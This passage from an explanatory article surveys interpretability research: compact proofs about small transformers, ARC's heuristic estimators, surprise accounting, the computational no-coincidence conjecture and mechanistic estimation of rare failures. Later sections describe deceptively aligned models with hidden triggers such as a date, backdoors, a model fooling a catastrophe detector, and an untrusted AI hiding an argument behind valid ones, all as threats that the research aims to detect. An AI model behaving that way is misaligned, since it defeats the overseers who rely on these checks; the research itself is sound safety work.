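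They also find that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The pattern "larger numbers attract more attention" fits some networks better than others. The researchers measure the fit by dividing the strength of this pattern in the attention table by that of the next strongest pattern. The ratio averages about 620. Among proofs that rely on the pattern, networks with a higher ratio tend to have tighter bounds. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio goes with an accuracy bound about 2 percentage points higher, and the ratio accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the bound. For longer sequences, it accounts for between 22 and 42 percent.

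When all the strategies are pooled, however, proofs that use more understanding tend to give *worse* bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and they lose accuracy by leaving out details. Among proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses ways of judging explanations of networks, describes the same tension between a tight bound and a compact proof.

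### Why small errors become large bounds

An explanation never fits a trained network perfectly. The part left over often looks like random noise and has little effect, but a proof has to show that its effect is small.

Suppose 100 numbers enter a layer, each with an error of 0.01 in either direction. The layer multiplies each number by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the sum is typically off by 0.1 × √100 × 0.01 = 0.01. If all the errors point the same way after the multiplication, the sum is off by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1. After four such layers, the typical error is still 0.01, but the worst case is 100, and a proof that uses only the sizes of the errors has to allow for that worst case.

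Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error, and they measured it in one of their networks. Four matrices, multiplied together, determine how much attention each number receives. Before the final scaling, the score rises by about 7 for each step up in the number's size. Once the main patterns are removed, what remains changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, about a quarter of that rise. But finding this out requires multiplying the matrices, which the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. Methods that take less computation give worst-case limits of 43, 97 or 2,732 for the same change.

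A limit of 2,732 equals about 390 steps on a scale that has only 63, so it is useless. A limit of 97 equals about 14 steps, so a proof that uses it can't rule out that the network attends more to 40 than to 50. If we count every sequence with a competitor less than 14 below the largest number as an error, about 40 percent of the sequences remain. That is roughly in line with the average bound of 31.6 percent for the treatment of attention that needs the least computation. Multiplying out some of the matrices lowers the limit to 5.67, which is less than one step, and proofs of that type reach 67.5 percent.

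The researchers speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the noise does not accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the noise with typical-case ones. ARC, which funded the study, pursues this approach.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement. They studied networks that receive two ways of rearranging five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed, and turned their explanation into a proof:

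1. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer beats the others in the idealized network. Because of a symmetry, this margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, it finds a limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

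The program took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force. Across 100 trained networks, the average accuracy bound was 50.4 percent. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks, but proved nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks in thele latter group did depart from the explanation. Among the 55 percent of networks without known departures, the average bound was 91.7 percent.

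One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network, although it describes real properties of individual neurons. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a good bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a bad one as only weak evidence against it, since an unnecessarily pessimistic step in the proof can also weaken the bound. Interventions on the network, a more common test, were less informative here because they gave similar results even on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit.

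*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with a layer of neurons that each output zero for negative inputs, which the largest-of-four networks lack. Most language models contain many such layers. The paper's networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier researchers knew what went into the neuron layer and what came out, but they could confirm this only by running the layer on every input.

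Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which has an exact formula. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from it. For their main network, this gives upper bounds of 48 to 70 percent on the layer's relative error, without the need to run the layer on every input. The actual error is only 3 to 5 percent. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no way to account for this with little computation. Their result covers only the neuron layer and doesn't bound the accuracy of the whole network.

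### Attempts on language models

In all these studies, people had to write a new proof strategy for each type of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, describes how to produce the proof automatically. It uses a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of a few features from a long list. The program first assumes that this description is exact and works out how well the model would then perform. It then has to limit the difference between the description and the real model. If ε_l is the largest possible error at layer l, then

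ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + δ_l,

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and δ_l is the new error that arises there. If K_l is always 2, an error in one layer may be 1,024 times as large ten layers later.

New errors arise partly because several features affect the same neuron at once. In standard crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the feature activity at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raises this share to 60 percent with almost no loss in the quality of the description. The resulting bounds are informative for individual layers of neurons but still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole model.

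Others have obtained guarantees for larger language models by covering far fewer inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study networks that stand in for one layer of a model and make its activity easier to interpret. They prove a limit on how much the stand-in can differ from the real layer when synonyms replace some of the words in a given sentence. In GPT-2, an early language model, the limits are looser in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind reduced its limit by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed.

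This may reflect GPT-2 as much as the stand-in, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word 21 percent of the time. The method works on one layer at a time because current verifiers can't follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so its guarantees don't extend to the model's answers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise proves, for pretrained transformers, that a mechanism observed on one input persists on similar inputs. Such results are useful for checking an explanation near a particular input, but they don't provide a bound over all inputs.

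### How far does Gross expect the method to scale?

Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet seen anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. He considers noise the biggest problem. Further training might remove noise that does nothing useful, and he was advising projects that were trying this. But some of what looks like noise in one part of a network has an important function in another, so training can't simply remove it.

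For this, Gross suggests reorganizing the network so that things that happen to work on average work systematically. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so features stored along them hardly interfere. But proving this for a given set of directions means comparing every pair, and a million features have about 500 billion pairs. If the directions followed a known pattern, a short argument could cover all of them. He also likes the idea of checking a random sample of the possible interactions, which would give a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

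He sees some progress towards automation. Bounding the difference between an idealized network and the real one is tedious, but the work was the same for the largest-of-four, rearrangement and addition networks. Training a crosscoder can take a lot of computation, but this is part of finding the proof and doesn't make the proof longer. AI systems that write proofs could do more of the search. But he expected the crosscoder bounds to prove nothing for whole models, and a year later this turned out to be correct.

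Gross says that he began by looking for proofs, and that the project gradually became more about measuring how well people understand a network. The method has been more successful for this second purpose. Wu and colleagues learned which of their networks they had misunderstood, even though all of them were small enough to check by brute force. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can work for large models, and that much depends on whether interpretability can scale.

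A compact proof also needs a precise definition of success. The task of naming the largest number has one. For language models, the crosscoder project aims to bound a model's average error in predicting the next word on a fixed collection of texts. A tight bound would show that people understand a lot about how the model predicts text, but a model can predict text very well and still give harmful advice. The theorem allows any mathematically defined score, which could include a score for harm, but nobody has written one for open-ended conversation.

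## What confidence does a heuristic explanation give?

ARC concluded from the work on compact proofs that guarantees of this kind are not realistic for large networks, however well people understand them. Any explanation of a large network will leave out many small interactions unrelated to the behavior in question, and a proof would have to show that they never add up to anything important.

That means proving a *lack* of structure, which mathematicians can rarely do even in simple cases. In 2025 they still had no proof that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody had a reason to doubt it. People who study neural networks also assume a lack of structure without proof. Researchers found a curve-detecting neuron in an image-recognition network that excites a later curve-detecting neuron. To prove that the first helps to activate the second, they would have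 to rule out a third neuron that cancels its signal, but they assumed there was none because nobody had seen one.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes fifteen balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table and roll in random directions at one meter per second. If we treat the balls as independent, each has almost exactly a 50 percent chance of being on the left after 20 seconds. Physicists use the same reasoning for gases with far more particles. But this reasoning would give completely wrong answers for a system in which life evolves, so a proof that it works for a large system would have to show that life is unlikely to evolve there.

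### The presumption of independence

ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure until someone points some out. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y],

where E stands for the average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence.

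The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs.

But the two events are related, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. The chance that both are odd is 1/2, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give, so the estimate doubles to 12,494. The chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, rather than 4/9, which lowers the estimate to 9,370. The same correction for multiples of 5 gives 8,785, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to 8,248, compared with a true count of 8,169.

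Each of these figures was a reasonable estimate given the relations noticed by then. The first correction was valid, but it more than doubled the error. Someone may always notice another relation, so the conclusion is defeasible.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish errors due to chance from errors due to overlooking something. The corrected argument predicts one or two pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, but that difference needs no explanation beyond chance. For primes that differ by 1, the same reasoning again gives 6,247 pairs below a million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. In fact, one number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility that the argument had missed a fact like this.

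A *heuristic estimator* would make this kind of reasoning precise. It is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want its estimate for a sum to equal the sum of its estimates. They also want it to give estimates that agree with proofs, to be unaffected by irrelevant arguments, and to treat two quantities as independent when no argument connects them. They knew of no program that does all this. Their best attempt tracks selected correlations through a calculation, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square, which can't be negative. ARC's *Research update*, on a later paper, still describes the estimator as a hypothetical algorithm. For now, people have to judge informally which heuristic arguments are valid.

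### Counting surprise

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by *surprise accounting*, which adds two quantities. The first is how surprising the explanation itself is, meaning how many things in it just happened to work out. The second is how surprising the behavior remains given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin flip.

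ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight TRUE or FALSE inputs. Its two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, process the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look randomly chosen, but the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

1. Without an explanation, each output might as well be a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row amount to **256 bits** of surprise.
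2. The final gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits. Noticing that the gate is OR rather than AND costs 1 bit, for a total of **107.25 bits**.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where the inputs enter, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other has none, and after that the two halves match. This covers 15 pairs of positions and costs 15 bits. It makes the results of the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, so the final gate should give TRUE 78.125 percent of the time. The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, and the total is **107.17 bits**.
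4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. These seven pairs cost 7 bits. One half therefore always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE, and so is the output. No surprise remains, and the total is the 1 + 15 + 7 = **23 bits** spent on the explanation.

Only the last explanation amounts to a proof, but surprise accounting can compare all of them. It also shows why checking every input explains so little. A brute-force proof consists of 256 separate results that each happened to be TRUE, which is as surprising as the original fact.

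The third step reduced the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth, which builds on it, reduced it by 84 bits. A search that stopped when improvements became small could therefore stop just before finding the explanation that settles the question. ARC suggests a better test: compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This works for the circuit because its designer made one half at random and then copied and negated it. For a trained network, ARC expects to have to build the explanation during training so that it accounts for how the weights were optimized.

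The method also needs a known behavior to explain, but a developer wants to find out whether a model ever does something harmful. ARC proposes starting from what tests can establish. If sampling showed that the circuit gives TRUE on at least 99 percent of inputs, the best explanation would probably still be the 23-bit one, which shows that the circuit gives TRUE on all of them.

### An estimate for the largest-of-four network

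Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies this approach to the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied. Its explanation roughly follows their cubic proof, but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. In the earlier example of small errors passing through four layers, approximating gives an error of 0.01, while assuming the worst case gives 100.

According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. The cubic proof gave an average bound of 95.3 percent for networks that were right 99.9 percent of the time. The comparison is inexact because Wu estimates the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and only for sequences without repeated numbers, which make up about 91 percent of all sequences of four.

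The cubic proof also identifies millions of sequences on which the network is provably right, whereas an estimate of average accuracy can't identify any. We only know that Wu's estimate is good because the network is small enough to run on every input. He also treated the estimator and the argument as a single object made for this task. His result is therefore good evidence that the errors in this network mostly cancel, as the presumption of independence predicts, but it doesn't test a general method for deciding which arguments to accept.

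### Does every coincidence have a reason?

If a network's behavior could depend on structure that nobody can describe, even a perfect search for explanations might miss it. ARC believes this doesn't happen, based on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Eric Neyman argues in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) that if the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π, there should be an explanation that makes this understandable, even if it fell short of a proof.

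In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that as one counts upward, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 nearly always outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1, although one would expect a tie. Mathematicians later found a heuristic reason, but as of 2025 their only proof still assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Under the principle, a coincidence needs a reason only if it is much less likely than the length of its description would suggest. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that 10 bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance, about ten will come true without any special reason.

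Neyman's formal version is about reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into another 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that none of them does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

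The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a fast program, called a verifier, that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, there is some short advice that makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow at most like a power of the circuit's size.

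The verifier may accept some circuits that don't have the property, and Neyman argues that this is unavoidable. Suppose a circuit passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the rest without using them. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the property holds with a probability of about 37 percent. When it does hold, there may be no further reason for it, so advice pointing out that the first n bits are unchanged should be enough for the verifier to accept. But the same advice works for the other 63 percent of such circuits, so the verifier accepts those too. Acceptance therefore means that the property could plausibly hold by coincidence, but it may still be false.

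The conjecture is much weaker than NP = coNP, but it would be equivalent to it if the second condition covered every circuit without the property. NP = coNP would mean that every true statement in a very broad class has a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### The evidence for the conjecture

Part of the case is historical. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found adequate heuristic explanations for most of the regularities they have studied closely. They randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal standard it is hard to know how often one could argue just as convincingly for a false statement. They also say that mathematicians avoid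 subjects without enough structure for proofs, which makes number theory a favorable place to look.

Neyman reports that ARC has also experimented with small reversible circuits. Those with the property had such obvious structure that one could see at a glance why it held. But small circuits leave little room for a complicated reason. ARC had earlier tried a version of the principle about counting triangles in random graphs, but that version turned out to be true for a relatively uninteresting reason.

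Glauber De Bona's *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. He starts with a verifier that wrongly accepts up to 1 percent of the circuits without the property. He then translates each circuit into a second one, which lacks the property only if the verifier was wrong to accept the first. A new verifier accepts a circuit only if the old one accepts both. If the old verifier rejects at least some fixed share of the second circuits that lack the property, repeating the procedure makes the rate of wrong acceptances as low as one likes. With this assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which are harder to believe. The advice may become enormously longer with each repetition, so the argument does not show that the conjecture implies NP = coNP.

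De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but he expects a disproof to be very hard. It would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP, which was still an open problem in early December 2026, so nobody has disproved the conjecture. A proof may be impossible, since Neyman thinks the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. In that case, confidence that explanations exist would itself have to be heuristic.

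In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) extend the question to neural networks. They first ask when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they find that its outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, a common S-shaped function, meets both conditions, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets them only if one subtracts about 0.4 from its output.

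They then propose a conjecture about tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output with every position negative. As stated, this isn't rare enough. Each input has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so if the outputs are independent, about 37 percent of random networks have the property. A verifier can't accept all of these and still reject 99 percent of random networks. The property would be extremely rare if it covered only half of the output positions.

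Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true, so their paper sets up the question but gives no evidence either way. They say that if the original conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviors leave structure people can detect. If it is false, they say, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Neyman says a disproof might cause ARC to lose faith in its approach and change direction.

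### Wrong estimates without a mistake

Even if every coincidence has a reason, someone may rely on an estimate before anyone has found the reason. Consider the equation a³ + b³ = c³ for positive whole numbers. Treating cubes as randomly placed, Christiano and colleagues predict about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and at least one solution overall with probability 1. A search up to a million finds none. Under their assumption, this had about a 5 percent chance of happening, so it is only a weak hint that something is wrong.

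The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A much more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. The simple estimate was right for the similar equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. It predicts infinitely many solutions, and although Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, mathematicians found some in 1988.

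Valid arguments can also mislead when someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone looking for misleading arguments will usually find some. This is a serious disadvantage compared with proof. People can safely use a proof from an AI system they don't trust, but the same system could present a valid heuristic argument to hide a more important one.

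ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that whenever one does, a more sophisticated argument would explain the failure. Its example is an estimate of how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, which assumes that half of them do and that whether one number does reveals nothing about the others. If the second assumption were false, the estimate could be badly wrong, but ARC holds that there would then be a reason, and that adding it to the argument would correct the estimate. The Riemann hypothesis supports this assumption, since it implies that over long ranges the even and odd cases balance almost as closely as coin flips would.

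The cubes also support ARC's reply, since their failure did have an explanation. But ARC claims only that an explanation exists. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which introduces the matching sampling principle, shows how an estimate can go wrong before anyone finds the explanation. Suppose a network takes 100 bits and always outputs 1, but the only available argument leads to an estimate of 0 for its average output. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. It counts those 100 results but keeps its estimate of 0 for all the other inputs, so it puts the average at about 10⁻²⁸. A tester who saw the same results would conclude that the average was close to 1.

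In this case, people would at least learn from the tests that an explanation was missing. But if the network misbehaved on only one in a trillion inputs and the explanation missed the reason, the tests would not reveal the gap.

No theorem establishes how much searching is enough. The estimate for twin primes deserves a lot of confidence because generations of number theorists have looked for further corrections. Cryptographers have spent years looking for structure in SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, so it is reasonable to treat its outputs as random. A newly trained network has not been studied in this way, so confidence in its explanation would have to come from a search that ARC hopes to automate.

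So far ARC has had little success with such searches. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any nontrivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag." ARC's *AlgZoo* offers networks with at most 1,408 parameters as challenging tests.

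## Can explanations predict a network's rare failures better than testing it?

ARC wants explanations mainly so that an algorithm can use them to estimate how likely a network is to cause a catastrophe. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate. The Alignment Research Center starts from a simple scheme:

1. Build a *catastrophe detector*, a program that examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. A group of AI models could do this by investigating each output at length.
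2. Search for a distribution of inputs on which the model would set off the detector as often as possible.
3. Train the model to set it off as rarely as possible on that distribution, and go back to step 2.

The detector may be far too slow to check every output once the model is in use, so training has to remove the failures beforehand. Ordinary adversarial training needs specific inputs that make the model fail, but this training only needs a *kind* of input on which the estimated probability of failure is relatively high.

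A model that is smarter than the detector might learn to fool it. ARC hopes to prevent this by also using explanations to work out why the detector normally returns 0, then flagging any output for which it returns 0 for an unusual reason. But even with a perfect detector, developers would still need to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling to detect, a problem called low-probability estimation. A developer who runs the model 10,000 times will probably see no failures whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion, so training has no failures to learn from.

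Rare failures matter most when a distribution shift can make them common. The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptively aligned model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC illustrates the advantage of understanding a network with a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one output in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

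10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each of the three conditions separately would take about three million, though that is a little optimistic, because with a million runs per condition there is a 75 percent chance that at least one condition never occurs. With ten million runs per condition, the estimate would usually be right to within a factor of two or so, still using a tiny fraction of the runs that direct sampling needs.

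The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but the weights may not be enough to determine whether they are. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, considers a model in *Low Probability Estimation* that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But if one in a hundred of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times higher. The sample would probably not reveal this correlation.

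This correlation is a fact about what people write, not about the network. ARC answers that an estimate only has to reflect whatever the model has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it rules out useful forecasts of everyday misbehavior, since there is no reason to expect a model to have learned how often users will provoke it. ARC's answer is more convincing for a scheming model, which needs some estimate of when its opportunity will come.

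### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture is that understanding a network should never be worse than testing it. To state this precisely, let M be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x and returns a number, such as the detector's verdict. The *matching sampling principle* is that every network design has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

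- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than sampling would give:

  E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

- G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble tested ones.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has time for 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimator's typical error may be at most 0.005. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic," so the principle is not yet a fully precise conjecture.

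The argument is that when a simple estimate is wrong, the reason is either structure or chance. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 percent of inputs when a simple calculation gives 50 percent, perhaps because several gates share an input. The simple calculation gives "(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)" a 1/16 chance of being true, because it treats the two halves as independent. An explanation that accounts for the shared x₂ corrects the estimate to 1/8.

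Or perhaps only ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations, a number that nothing explains. Once the explanation identifies the ten bits, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, while random sampling would still be off by about 0.016 after 1,024 runs. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would typically be off by 0.011 and sampling by 0.022. Because much of the answer in such cases is unexplainable chance, ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

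Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to predict rare failures, however. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion in every context, and there is time for 10,000 runs. Sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero, so an estimator that always answered zero would meet the error condition. ARC expects that a mechanistic method able to match sampling on *every* network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The plan for preventing catastrophes depends on this expectation, which the principle doesn't imply.

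Because the question depends on the context c, the explanation can't just contain the answer. In the prescription example, c might be the patient's medical history and x the rest of the case. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers. ARC can't demand accuracy for every context, because a context might encode a complicated program that the explanation doesn't cover, so the guarantee is an average-case one.

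The principle also guarantees only that a good explanation exists. In a version ARC calls "train and explain," a second algorithm produces the explanation alongside training. It uses the same random choices as the training algorithm, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition then averages over training runs as well as contexts. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

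Observing training can also reveal facts that would be hard to establish afterwards. Suppose the training algorithm tries a million sets of weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. An observer can record this, but may have no short way to prove it from the final weights. ARC therefore doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. Checking could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which would be infeasible for a model with a trillion weights.

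### Following a distribution through a network

The principle is easiest to test on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of such networks without running them on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, here usually ReLU, to each result. The width n is the number of values each layer produces.

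The method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the numbers at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with the inputs, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.
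2. It calculates what the layer's weights do to the cumulants. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, and exact formulas exist for such sums.
3. It approximates the effect of ReLU. A normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 afterwards. If two such numbers have a covariance of 0.1, the main term of the approximation lowers it to 0.025, and the exact figure is 0.026.
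4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and returns the average at the output.

Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. If the algorithm tracks them up to order K, its squared error falls like 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. To achieve this, the algorithm has to handle variances, and similar higher-order terms, separately and more carefully than covariances. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the errors in approximating it fade as the network widens, but a neuron's variance doesn't shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

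One run of the network takes about n² steps, so sampling needs about n²/ε² steps for a squared error of ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε², a factor of n fewer. Much of the saving comes from storing cumulants in a factored form. At width 256 there are 16.8 million third-order cumulants, one for each ordered triple of neurons, but the size of the factored form grows like n² instead of n³.

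The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes that the function at each neuron is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, although Wu and colleagues expect they can remove this restriction. Because the theorem ignores constant factors, it doesn't imply a 256-fold gain at width 256.

They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of that width, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold.

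### Estimating rare events

To study rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it outputs 1 if a number exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling that many times is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 percent at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it remained the best method down to nearly 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

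This is good evidence that one can estimate a probability far too small to measure by sampling. But the rare event here lies in the tail of a smooth, nearly normal distribution, whose shape a few summary numbers largely determine. The second-best method used samples to estimate three such numbers, the first three cumulants of the value before the threshold is applied, and extrapolated from them.

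A backdoor is a different kind of rare event. If a trigger that appears once in a billion inputs adds 10 to a network's output, it changes the average by 10⁻⁸ and the third cumulant by about 10⁻⁶. The backdoor would therefore barely affect an estimate built from low-order cumulants. Detecting it would require an explanation that identified the part of the network that responds to the trigger.

The estimates can also guide training, because a program can calculate how they change with each weight. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using estimates of the average difference between them instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because random sampling errors tend to cancel over many training steps, while errors in a mechanistic estimate may all be in the same direction.

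Ordinary training may never sample a rare, dangerous event, so the model may not be prepared for it. Training with a mechanistic estimate could teach the model to avoid the event without encountering it. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, good mechanistic estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaves well on every training input. ARC adds that it is a long way from training such models this way.

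### How well does the method handle depth?

Unlike sampling, cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as a network gets deeper, because each layer adds approximation errors to those of the last. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K. For K = 3, doubling the depth would then make the squared error eight times as large. In their tests at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

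The method was also often slower than sampling in running time. Most of that time went to a small share of the arithmetic, which the researchers had written in slow Python code. They expect better programming to fix this, which seems plausible, but it won't stop errors from growing with depth.

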